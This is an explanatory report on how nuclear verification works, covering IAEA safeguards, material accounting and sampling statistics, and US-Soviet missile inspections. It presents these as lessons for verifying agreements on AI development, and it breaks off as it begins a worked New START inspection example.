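# How international nuclear verification works, how intrusive it is, and what it implies for verifying AI development

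## What nuclear verification is for and how the regimes developed

Nuclear verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether states are keeping their agreements about nuclear weapons and material. States declare what they hold and where they keep it. Inspectors visit to count and measure, and seals, cameras and satellites provide evidence between visits. The practice began on a small scale in the late 1950s and now covers most of the world's civilian nuclear industry. For about three decades, with gaps, it also covered US and Russian missile bases.

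Nuclear arms control has a longer record of verification than any other branch of arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in all other fields since the Second World War (on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe). Baker assembled the record to ask whether states could verify an agreement on AI development, in which inspectors would check the specialised chips that train large models. How far the nuclear experience applies to AI depends on what the nuclear methods are for and on some physical facts that made them workable.

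### What verification has to do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that civilian nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its system of accounting, inspection and monitoring is called safeguards. According to the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*, the aim is to detect any diversion of "significant quantities" of material in good time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb.

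Detection has to be timely because other governments lose their chance to bargain, impose sanctions or threaten force if inspectors learn that plutonium is missing only after someone has built it into a weapon. The less work it would take to turn material into a weapon, the sooner inspectors need to notice its loss, so they check nearly usable material more often.

To deter cheating, verification must also make a government considering it expect that inspectors would catch it. Baker argues that a weak system neither deters violators nor helps anyone stop a violation under way, and that it also tempts states that would rather comply to break the rules first, for fear that the other side already has. This argument assumes that states can tell a weak system from a strong one, and that they face either a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, or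 a low-trust assurance game, in which both prefer mutual restraint but neither wants to be the only one showing it. Good evidence that the other side is complying may be enough by itself to keep a state compliant in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma verification helps only if states caught cheating face a penalty.

An honest state also needs a way to show that it is honest. Giving up weapons does little to reassure neighbours who cannot confirm it. Libya, for example, agreed in 2003 to disclose its secret nuclear programme and let outsiders verify its elimination. Safeguards also help trade. According to the Department of Energy, they allow exporters to sell nuclear technology with some assurance that the buyer will not misuse it.

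The burden of proof falls, at least formally, on the inspected state. Baker calls this principle "guilty until verified innocent", because the IAEA can report a state when it is unable to verify compliance, without having to prove a diversion. Baker adds that in practice the agency seems to reserve such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. The agency worded its November 2026 report on Iran carefully. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, it said it could not conclude that there had been no diversion of declared material, which is different from finding that Iran had diverted it.

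Verification is separate from enforcement. The IAEA's board of 35 governments can report a state to the UN Security Council, but the main non-proliferation treaty specifies no penalties, so governments decide what happens next.

### Why inspectors track uranium, plutonium and missiles

Baker notes that obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that design and assembly are simple by comparison. The material is also unusually easy to track because it is rare and emits radiation.

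A nuclear explosion requires a fast chain reaction. A neutron splits a nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons, and those split further nuclei before the device blows itself apart. In practice, the two materials that matter are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and the steps for making a bomb differ between them.

Uranium from a mine contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same but cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Modern plants pass a gas containing uranium through long chains of fast-spinning centrifuges, each of which slightly separates the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. The IAEA classifies uranium as highly enriched from 20 per cent. The 2015 agreement with Iran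 capped its enrichment at 3.67 per cent. The IAEA estimates that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the strikes of June 2025.

Uranium at 60 per cent has already had most of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 per cent, the level used in weapons. Well over half of that work goes into reaching the level of reactor fuel. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If a plant loses none of these, it has to remove about 809 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 3.67 per cent, another 156 or so to reach 20 per cent, another 23 to reach 60 per cent, and about 4 more to reach 90 per cent. Real plants do lose some uranium-235 in their waste, and the work of the centrifuges is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but the general pattern holds. The same machines are used throughout, and operators can rearrange centrifuges that make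 fuel so that they make bomb material.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside reactors, where uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and becomes plutonium-239 through two radioactive decays. It remains in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium. This route requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant, but with some reactor types it requires no enrichment.

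Both routes branch off from the ordinary fuel cycle, in which uranium is mined and milled, converted to gas, enriched, made into fuel, used in a reactor, and then stored or reprocessed. A ban on everything that could serve a weapon would therefore shut down much of nuclear power. Under safeguards, the state instead keeps its industry and lets inspectors follow the material through it.

For countries that already have large arsenals, the agreements focused on delivery vehicles (missiles and heavy bombers) because warheads are small and their designs are secret. Missile silos are large, expensive and visible from orbit, and radar can track test flights. The limits mostly applied to "deployed" weapons, those ready for launch. Missiles can still be hard to count because some travel on road or rail vehicles. Counting them also does not establish the number of warheads, since one missile can carry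 several that separate in flight and head for different targets.

### Three families of agreement

Agreements against proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, are based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. By Baker's count, all but ten of the world's states have made these commitments.

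The inspectors are a small international staff. The Department of Energy put their number at about 270 and the 2020 budget for nuclear verification at some 148 million euros, which it compared with the more than five billion dollars a year that New York City spends on its police. States' obligations are also unequal, because non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards on all their nuclear material and plants, while the five nuclear-weapon states accept them only on those they choose to offer.

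The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, verify their arms limits reciprocally, without an international agency. Each side watches the other with its own satellites and, under the later treaties, sends officials to the other's bases, usually under escort and within an annual quota. A government negotiating such a treaty knows it will have to grant the other side any right it gains, so it has reason both to seek more access and to limit it.

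Test bans rely mostly on remote sensors. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, and two later US-Soviet treaties capped the size of underground explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear tests. A network of about 300 stations detects waves in the ground, the oceans and the air and samples the air for radioactive particles, and analysts use these signals to locate the source. The 1996 treaty would add on-site inspections, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

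### From single reactors to whole states

The earliest safeguards agreements were item-specific. Each covered particular items, such as one reactor or one shipment of fuel, but not the rest of the country. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, still have agreements of this kind. Under the NPT, safeguards cover the whole state, and the IAEA wrote a standard text for this, INFCIRC/153. Agreements based on it are called comprehensive safeguards agreements.

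In the same years, the United States and the Soviet Union sought to limit long-range missiles without letting in each other's inspectors. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a US State Department account, describes intensive research into verification that required no access to the other side's territory. The negotiators settled on "national technical means", a deliberately vague phrase for a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the resulting agreements, SALT I, in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

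Reconnaissance satellites were already flying before the Interim Agreement, which gave them new legal protection. Article V, as reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), commits each party to use its national technical means consistently with international law, not to interfere with the other party's, and not to use deliberate concealment to impede them. Later treaties built on this rule. Baker's examples of banned conduct include jamming satellites and draping nets over mobile missiles. START I also banned hiding the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, apart from 11 permitted uses of encryption or sealed capsules a year. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, recalled non-interference as one of the earliest and easiest points of agreement, perhaps because it doesn't require either side to let anyone in. But satellites cannot see through a factory roof or count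 the warheads under a nose cone, so the two powers eventually turned to on-site inspections for that.

In the timeline below, the dates for the IAEA instruments and the Iran agreement come from the Department of Energy, and the dates for START I and New START come from Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

| Year | Agreement | What it brought to verification |
|---|---|---|
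| From 1957 | Item-specific safeguards | IAEA checks on particular reactors, plants or material |
| 1972 | SALT I | National technical means, with no interference and no deliberate concealment |
| 1972 | Comprehensive safeguards (INFCIRC/153) | Safeguards on all nuclear material in a non-nuclear-weapon state |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | US and Soviet inspectors on each other's soil, some of them permanently at factory gates |
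| 1991 | START I | Inspections extended to long-range missiles and bombers; openness of flight-test data |
| 1997 | Additional Protocol | A voluntary supplement to comprehensive safeguards: wider declarations, access to more places |
| 2010 | New START | Up to 18 inspections a year each, under a cap of 1,550 deployed warheads |
| 2015 | Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) | Limits on Iran's nuclear programme, with extra monitoring |

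Baker observes that each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for the long-range missiles that mattered more. Failure also led to stronger verification, as when the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors prompted the Additional Protocol. But later treaties were not always stricter, and SORT, a US-Russian treaty that took effect in 2003, had fewer monitoring provisions than START I.

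As of December 2026, no treaty limits the long-range nuclear arms of the United States and Russia, for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). The November summit of the US, Chinese and Russian presidents ended with a pledge of dialogue on nuclear risks but no plan for arms-control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). In Iran, the IAEA has had no access to the bombed nuclear sites since June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Tehran's latest answer is that the agency cannot demand inspections without condemning the strikes (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

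### What makes a regime intrusive

Intrusiveness is how far a regime reaches into a state's sites, records and secrets. It has five dimensions, and a regime can score high on one and low on another.

Depth is what inspectors may do once they arrive, which can include looking around, taking measurements, removing samples, reading records and questioning staff. Notice is the time between announcing a visit and making it, and the shorter it is, the less a state can hide. A right of refusal lets the host decline a visit, delay it or offer an alternative, and the consequences of using that right matter as much as whether it exists on paper. Continuity ranges from occasional visits to constant monitoring by people or cameras. Coverage is the number and kind of places inspectors can visit, from a short list of declared sites to almost anywhere in the country.

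Satellite monitoring under SALT I covered whole territories without needing anyone's permission, but it had almost no depth. Permanent monitoring at factory gates was continuous but covered only three plants across the two countries. A team of about 30 lived beside a missile plant and watched everything large enough to matter as it came out, without ever going inside. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors may ask to visit nearly any location in a state, but they come only occasionally. Each arrangement addressed a different concern about cheating and reflected what the host government would accept. Baker lists military and commercial secrets, money, interrupted work, privacy rights and national sovereignty among the pressures on negotiators, and these do not all affect the same aspect of verification. A factory manager may object most to continuous presence, whereas a defence ministry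 may tolerate a permanent team at the gate but refuse even an hour inside the building.

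## How inspectors decide what they must be able to detect

The standard safeguards agreement calls for timely detection if a state diverts significant quantities of nuclear material. Inspectors can plan visits only after someone has put numbers on "significant" and "timely" and set an acceptable probability of missing a diversion. These targets determine how often inspectors visit a plant and how many containers they measure. At some plants, inspectors cannot meet these targets by measurement alone.

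### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA lists the current quantities in the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, the threshold is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in roughly 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that Iran held before June 2025 contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities.

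The time limits are based on "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn a material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. In the table below, the conversion times come from the IAEA and the detection goals from the Department of Energy.

| Material | Time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
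| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months | 12 months |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything it needs, and they leave out the time to move the material and assemble the device. According to an older IAEA glossary, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time. The match is poor for metal, because a state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the device's parts well before the next one.

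Critics have argued for decades that the quantities are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a skilled designer could use less. The IAEA replies that its figures allow for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacturing, and are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. This reasonably explains why the figure is 8 kilograms when the bomb held 6. It is less convincing against critics who think a capable state could manage with 3 or 4, because such a state would need 8 only if it lost half or more of its material.

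The inspection goal also applies to each facility separately, so a state with several plants could take slightly less than a significant quantity from each. Lowering the significant quantity would partly address both objections. But at the largest plants, inspectors who rely on accounting cannot reliably detect the loss of even 8 kilograms.

### Balancing the books

Material accounting works much like stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator divides a plant into areas, measures everything that enters or leaves each area, and at intervals, usually once a year, measures what is there. Inspectors check the records and repeat some of the measurements. The result for each area is a single number:

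material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships out 7,960. It should hold 540 kilograms. If the operator finds 530, 10 kilograms are unaccounted for.

At most reactors, any discrepancy would need investigating, because the material is in fuel assemblies that inspectors can count. But a reprocessing plant handles plutonium as liquid and powder. Some of it sticks to pipes and filters, some leaves with the waste, and every measurement of weight, volume or concentration has an error. The plant's operator should therefore expect the measured amount of plutonium to differ from the recorded amount every year, and in some years to exceed it.

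The IAEA expects the standard deviation of the error in a material balance to be about 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5 per cent at a plant making plutonium fuel, 1 per cent at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25 per cent for stored waste. At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody took anything, the unaccounted figure would differ from zero by more than 80 kilograms in about one year in three. The missing 10 kilograms in the example, enough for a bomb, would therefore be unremarkable.

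Inspectors have to choose how large a shortfall should trigger an alarm. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, each of which may mean stopping the plant and implicitly accusing an honest state, while a higher one lets more real diversions pass as measurement error. The table shows this tradeoff for the 8,000-kilogram plant, assuming that measurement errors are normally distributed.

| Honest years with a false alarm | Alarm threshold | Chance of noticing a loss of 8 kg | Loss that inspectors would notice 95% of the time |
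|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 186 kg | 1% | 318 kg |
| 5% | 132 kg | 6% | 263 kg |
| 46% | 8 kg | 50% | 140 kg |

If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year when nothing is missing, they have only a 6 per cent chance of noticing that 8 kilograms are gone. To raise that to 50 per cent, they would have to accept false alarms in nearly half of the years when nothing is missing. In practice, the IAEA generally sets a very low false alarm rate, such as 1 per cent.

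Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this problem widely known in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington pressure group. Lyman (2005) revisited his argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Miller calculated the smallest loss that accounting could be expected to reveal as 3.29 × the relative error × the amount of plutonium processed between inventories. The factor 3.29 is twice 1.645, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 5 per cent risk on one side of the bell curve. It is doubled to limit both false alarms and missed diversions to 5 per cent. For Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, with one inventory a year, Miller calculated 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities.

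For a time, the IAEA accepted a looser target, based on what measurements at a given plant could achieve. By 1991 it had dropped that target from its criteria. Lyman notes that some people saw this as a tightening of standards, but he thinks it could also have been a way to hide how poorly accounting performed.

### Closing the books more often

The industry's main technical answer was near-real-time accounting. The operator keeps up-to-date data on every item and piece of equipment that holds nuclear material, including the measurement errors, and sends this data to inspectors with little delay. The operator estimates the plutonium inside running equipment when it can't be measured. Inspectors can then calculate a material balance every month, for example, without waiting for the annual inventory.

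Monthly balances help a good deal in detecting a sudden theft. If the 1 per cent error also held for a monthly balance, a month's throughput of about 667 kilograms would have an error of less than 7 kilograms. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent per test, inspectors would notice an abrupt loss of 8 kilograms about one time in three. But an operator could instead take two-thirds of a kilogram a month, which no single balance would reveal. Adding the months together helps with random errors, which partly cancel out, but not with systematic ones, such as a scale that always reads slightly high. Twelve tests a year at 5 per cent would also produce at least one false alarm in 46 per cent of years in which nothing was taken, so inspectors would have to raise the threshold and lose some of the improvement in detection.

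A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, cast doubt on how well near-real-time accounting worked in practice. In 2001 the operator, BNFL, and officials of Euratom, the European safeguards authority, described the plant's system as fully operational. In 2005 BNFL disclosed that a broken pipe had leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. According to Lyman, the loss went unnoticed for about eight months. In its own review, BNFL then described the accounting system as not designed to track material in anything close to real time, and Lyman concluded that the earlier claim had been a bluff. The accountants noticed the leak before anyone working on safety did, but they were months late by the one-month standard, even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

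Discrepancies can also last for years because resolving them is expensive. By 1994, about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan. The operator believed that the plutonium was stuck inside the equipment. An instrument built to measure it in place had an error of about 15 per cent, or some 10 kilograms, so inspectors could not rule out that enough for a bomb had left the plant. They wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, but the operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public. The clean-out took until late 1996 and cost about 100 million dollars. Afterwards, the operator said that less than 10 kilograms remained unaccounted for. This suggests that the plutonium had been in the plant all along, but the IAEA could not confirm it for years.

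### How many containers to check

An operator can hide a theft in measurement error without falsifying anything. Alternatively, the operator can take material out of storage containers and leave the records unchanged, so that the books still balance but some containers are empty. Inspectors can discover this only by measuring an emptied container. Measuring every container would be slow and costly, so they measure a random sample.

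Suppose a store holds N containers and a diverter has to empty r of them to obtain a significant quantity. If inspectors pick n containers at random, the chance that any particular empty one escapes the sample is 1 − n/N. The chance that all r escape is roughly that figure multiplied by itself r times, or (1 − n/N)^r. Inspectors decide on the risk of failure they will accept, β, and set the two equal:

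(1 − n/N)^r = β

n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

The IAEA uses this formula and rounds the answer up to the next whole number. In a store of 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, a diverter would have to empty four to get 8 kilograms, so r = 4. If inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing the theft, β = 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562, and 200 × (1 − 0.562) is about 87.5, so they have to check 88 containers. The formula is an approximation that slightly overstates the risk of missing the theft. The exact chance of missing all four empty containers in a sample of 88 is 9.6 per cent.

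The IAEA calls a 90 per cent chance of detection "high", 50 per cent "medium" and 20 per cent "low". In this store, inspectors would have to check 32 containers for a medium chance of detection and 11 for a low one. Moving from medium to high requires the largest increase in the number of containers checked.

Inspectors have to check about the same share of containers in a large store as in a small one, because they are looking for a fixed amount of plutonium, which becomes a smaller part of the total as the store grows. With 2,000 containers of the same kind, they would have to check 876, still about 44 per cent. Pollsters, by contrast, need about the same number of respondents for a large country as for a small one, because they are estimating a percentage.

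A cleverer diverter might remove a tenth of the plutonium from each of 40 containers. A sample of 12 would then have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but only a precise measurement would reveal such a small shortage. Inspectors therefore combine methods. They might check 88 containers with a quick instrument that detects whether plutonium is present, and measure 12 of those precisely. If a container's seal from an earlier visit is intact, they may not need to measure it again.

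### Random inspections as a game

The sampling formula works only if the operator cannot predict which containers inspectors will choose or when they will inspect. Mathematicians, including Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, have studied inspection as a game in which each side chooses its best move based on what it expects the other to do.

Suppose inspectors can staff three visits a year to a plant, and a diverter needs one month to turn stolen material into bomb parts. If the visits come every four months on known dates, the diverter can steal the material the day after one visit and finish long before the next. If inspectors instead pick three of the twelve months at random, there is a one in four chance that they visit during the month the diverter needs. But a random schedule may leave gaps of up to nine months within a year, whereas inspectors with fixed dates would discover the loss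 within four. Inspectors therefore have reason to combine the two, with some regular visits to limit the delay and some surprise visits to give them a chance of catching a quick theft in time.

The chance of discovery needed to deter a government from diverting material depends on the penalty. Let d be what the government gains from an undiscovered diversion, b what it loses if inspectors discover one, and P the chance that they do. The expected gain is (1 − P)d and the expected loss is Pb, so the government can expect no net gain if P is at least d/(b + d). If it would lose nine times what it stood to gain, a 10 per cent chance of discovery is enough. If the loss would only equal the gain, the chance must be 50 per cent, and if it would lose nothing, discovery must be certain. Nobody knows the real values of b and d, and the IAEA regards deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify.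 Still, weak enforcement by governments reduces b, so inspectors need a higher chance of discovering a diversion to deter it.

When every state complies, inspections find nothing and look like a waste of money. But if the inspectorate responded by stopping them, states would have a reason to cheat. Deterrence therefore depends on the inspectorate committing to keep inspecting plants where nobody expects to find anything, and on states believing that it will.

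The standard safeguards agreement allows the IAEA to carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. At fuel fabrication plants, inspectors make random visits at short notice with the help of a "mailbox", to which the operator regularly submits data on the plant's operations before knowing whether an inspection will follow. If inspectors then arrive, they compare the plant with figures that the operator can no longer change. Inspectors may also visit several plants at the same time, so that a state cannot get the same containers counted twice by moving them between plants.

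### From single plants to whole states

Between 1988 and 1995, the IAEA set out what its inspectors should do at each type of facility and how often. In these Safeguards Criteria, it assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a bomb, whatever was known about that state. It therefore inspected similar reactors in similar ways, even if one was in a country with no other nuclear industry and the other in a country that could reprocess its own fuel. Inspection effort depended on the amount of declared material, and the criteria were of little use against undeclared plants, as became clear in Iraq in 1991.

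Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace the move away from this practice through two stages, integrated safeguards and the state-level concept. Integrated safeguards apply to states that also have an Additional Protocol and for which the IAEA has reached the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to the Department of Energy, the IAEA reached this conclusion for 69 states in 2019. If the IAEA is confident that a country has no hidden reprocessing plant, spent fuel there is a less urgent concern, and inspectors can visit the storage sites less often.

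This saves effort, but if the IAEA wrongly concludes that there is no hidden plant, it will also have reduced its checks on the fuel that the plant needs. For this reason, Lyman argued that the agency should not pursue integrated safeguards at the expense of better accounting at declared plants.

Under the state-level concept, which the IAEA first named in its report for 2004, analysts begin with the country as a whole. They list the technically plausible routes to one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. For example, the country could divert spent fuel from a declared store, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant, and convert the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. The analysts estimate how long each route would take and decide which steps inspectors most need to be able to detect. They can then set a target for each step, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion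 of one significant quantity within a certain time. According to the Department of Energy, the IAEA has worked on state-level approaches for 131 states, which hold 97 per cent of the material under comprehensive safeguards agreements.

Critics object that tailored inspections may discriminate between states. Two countries with the same reactors and the same legal obligations may receive different numbers of visits, and a government that gets more of them may suspect that politics is the reason. The IAEA replies that it may consider only six factors:

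- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn about the state;
- the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities;
- the quality of its national accounting system;
- the agency's practical ability to use certain measures there, such as short-notice visits;
- the state's cooperation with the agency;
- the agency's past experience in the state.

The IAEA says that it assesses all six factors objectively, makes no judgement about a state's intentions when it analyses the possible routes to a bomb, and gains no new legal rights from the concept. Its claim of objectivity is convincing for the legal agreement and the nuclear industry, which outsiders can largely check for themselves, but cooperation and past experience leave more room for judgement. Treating every state the same would not obviously be fairer, because a country with one small reactor would face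 checks designed for a country that could reprocess plutonium.

Governments also have trouble checking the claim of objectivity, because the approach for each state is an internal IAEA document. The agency consults the state about only parts of it. *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019) recommends more transparency and consultation in response to renewed challenges to the agency's authority. Publishing the approaches in full would let states compare their treatment, but it would also show a government planning a diversion which routes inspectors watch least.

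## Declarations and inspections at declared sites

IAEA inspectors start from a government's declarations and compare them with what they find, whatever priorities the agency sets for that country. The United States and Russia checked each other's missiles and bombers similarly for most of the years between 1988 and 2020. In both cases, the government commits to figures before it knows which ones inspectors will check. Even one empty container or extra warhead then contradicts its declaration.

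### What a state tells the IAEA

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state runs a national accounting system, and the IAEA checks the results. Before a plant receives any nuclear material, the state sends the IAEA design information, which covers the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, the route that material takes through it, and the operator's plans for measuring that material. If the state considers a drawing especially sensitive, the IAEA must be ready to study it on the state's premises, so that no copy leaves the country. Inspectors may visit the plant to compare it with the drawings.

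The agency uses the design information to divide the plant into areas for material accounting and to choose "strategic points". Measurements and monitoring at these points should together provide all the information safeguards need under normal conditions. On routine inspections, inspectors have a right of access only to these points and to the plant's records. A state can also ask for a separate accounting area around a process that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves without needing to see what happens inside.

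Once the plant is running, the state must report every change in its inventory within 30 days of the end of the month of the change, and send a full material balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. If an operator moves plutonium on 1 March, the IAEA may not receive the report until 30 April, but it aims to detect a diversion of unirradiated plutonium within a month. Reports alone are therefore too slow for the most sensitive material. The state must also report any suspected unusually large loss without delay, but a government that is diverting material would not report it.

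### A routine inspection

The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most others. The notice lists the inspectors and the places they will visit. Some routine inspections are unannounced.

At the plant, inspectors check that the operator's records match the state's reports. They then check the material by counting items, reading identification numbers, and weighing or measuring a random sample of containers. They may watch the operator take chemical samples, keep duplicates for the IAEA to analyse, and test the operator's instruments against IAEA standards. At a reactor, inspectors mostly account for fuel assemblies, including the spent ones in cooling ponds.

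Inspectors may not operate any equipment or give orders to staff. If they want the operator to open a valve or move a container, they have to ask. Officials of the state may accompany them, as long as this does not delay the work.

The standard agreement also caps the amount of routine inspection. The cap depends on the plant's "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapon grade. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of reactor fuel at 4 per cent counts as 1.6 effective kilograms and a tonne at 90 per cent counts as 810. For larger plants that handle plutonium or uranium above 5 per cent, the cap is generally

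maximum inspection effort per year = 30 × √E person-days

where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, this comes to about 2,680 person-days, or seven inspectors on every day of the year. The cap for a reactor is 50 person-days. Because of the square root, a plant of twice the size may receive only about 41 per cent more inspection, even though the expected measurement error in kilograms roughly doubles.

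Each inspector also needs the state's approval. The IAEA proposes a person, and the state has 30 days to reply. The state can also withdraw its acceptance later, and the agency must then propose someone else. This lets a government keep out people it suspects of spying, but also people who know its plants well. In September 2023, for example, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's experienced inspectors. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the IAEA's board, but the agency must work without those inspectors in the meantime.

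Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field the year before, at over 1,400 facilities, and that the agency had drawn conclusions for 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is an average of about ten days per facility, though a reprocessing plant is inspected far more than a small research reactor. If the agency inspected the 8,000-kilogram plant up to the cap, that plant alone would take up nearly a fifth of all the days. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported just over 14,000 days for 2023, when the IAEA visited about 1,300 places, so inspectors now have more places to visit in roughly the same time.

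### The first inspections of missile bases

The INF Treaty banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Before it took effect on 1 June 1988, the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites. Each then used inspections to check the other's list at several stages.

Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, inspectors carried out baseline inspections at the listed sites to confirm the starting numbers. In the elimination inspections that followed, they watched the other side burn, blow up or cut apart its missiles. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the 1991 deadline. Whenever one side closed a site, the other could send a team to confirm that it no longer held or supported banned missiles.

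Each side also had a quota of short-notice inspections to check that the other had not brought missiles back. The quota was 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Inspectors gave 16 hours' notice before arriving in the country, but named the site only after landing. The hosts then had nine hours to take them there. The complete ban made these inspections simpler. Once the destruction was over, even one banned missile would be a violation, so inspectors did not have to check how many remained.

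The inspectors confirmed the destruction of the missiles but not of the warheads, which the owners could remove beforehand and keep. The START I treaty had a similar rule. *START I*, an article-by-article legal analysis of the treaty, explains that a side only had to remove the warheads before inspectors arrived to confirm a missile's elimination, and that the treaty did not limit what the side did with them afterwards.

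### START I and the data from test flights

START I, which took effect in 1994, limited long-range weapons without banning them, so each side needed a reliable count of the other's remaining weapons. The two governments exchanged a large database of missiles, launchers, bombers and sites, updated it every six months, and notified each other of changes in between. Inspectors could visit the listed bases to check the figures. If a container was large enough to hold a missile, an escort opened it. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* allowed inspectors to look inside, measure the contents if necessary, and make further checks if they still could not tell what the container held.

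Warheads were harder to count. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that number, regardless of how many it actually carried. A government could therefore have gained an advantage by declaring a low number for a missile that could carry more.

Test flights gave each side a way to check the other's declarations. START I required each side to hand over recordings of its missiles' telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in flight, such as its acceleration, and limited how much of it could be encrypted. Analysts could use the recordings to estimate a missile's throw-weight, which is the combined weight of its warheads and the equipment that carries and releases them. For some new types of missile, throw-weight also determined the minimum number of warheads each missile would count as carrying. According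 to the treaty text reproduced by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, this minimum was 40 per cent of the throw-weight, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type and rounded down. If a new missile had a throw-weight of 3,000 kilograms and its lightest warhead weighed 250 kilograms, the result would be 4.8, so the missile would count as carrying at least four warheads.

### One New START inspection, from notice to report

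New START took effect on 5 February 2011 and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for deployed missiles, missile submarines and bombers. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots and repair plants that held only non-deployed weapons, and at sites that a side said it no longer used for weapons.

The negotiators left little for inspectors and their hosts to argue about. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* even specifies that a team may bring two pocket calculators and ten flashlights. Suppose a US team is going to a Russian missile base for a Type One inspection.

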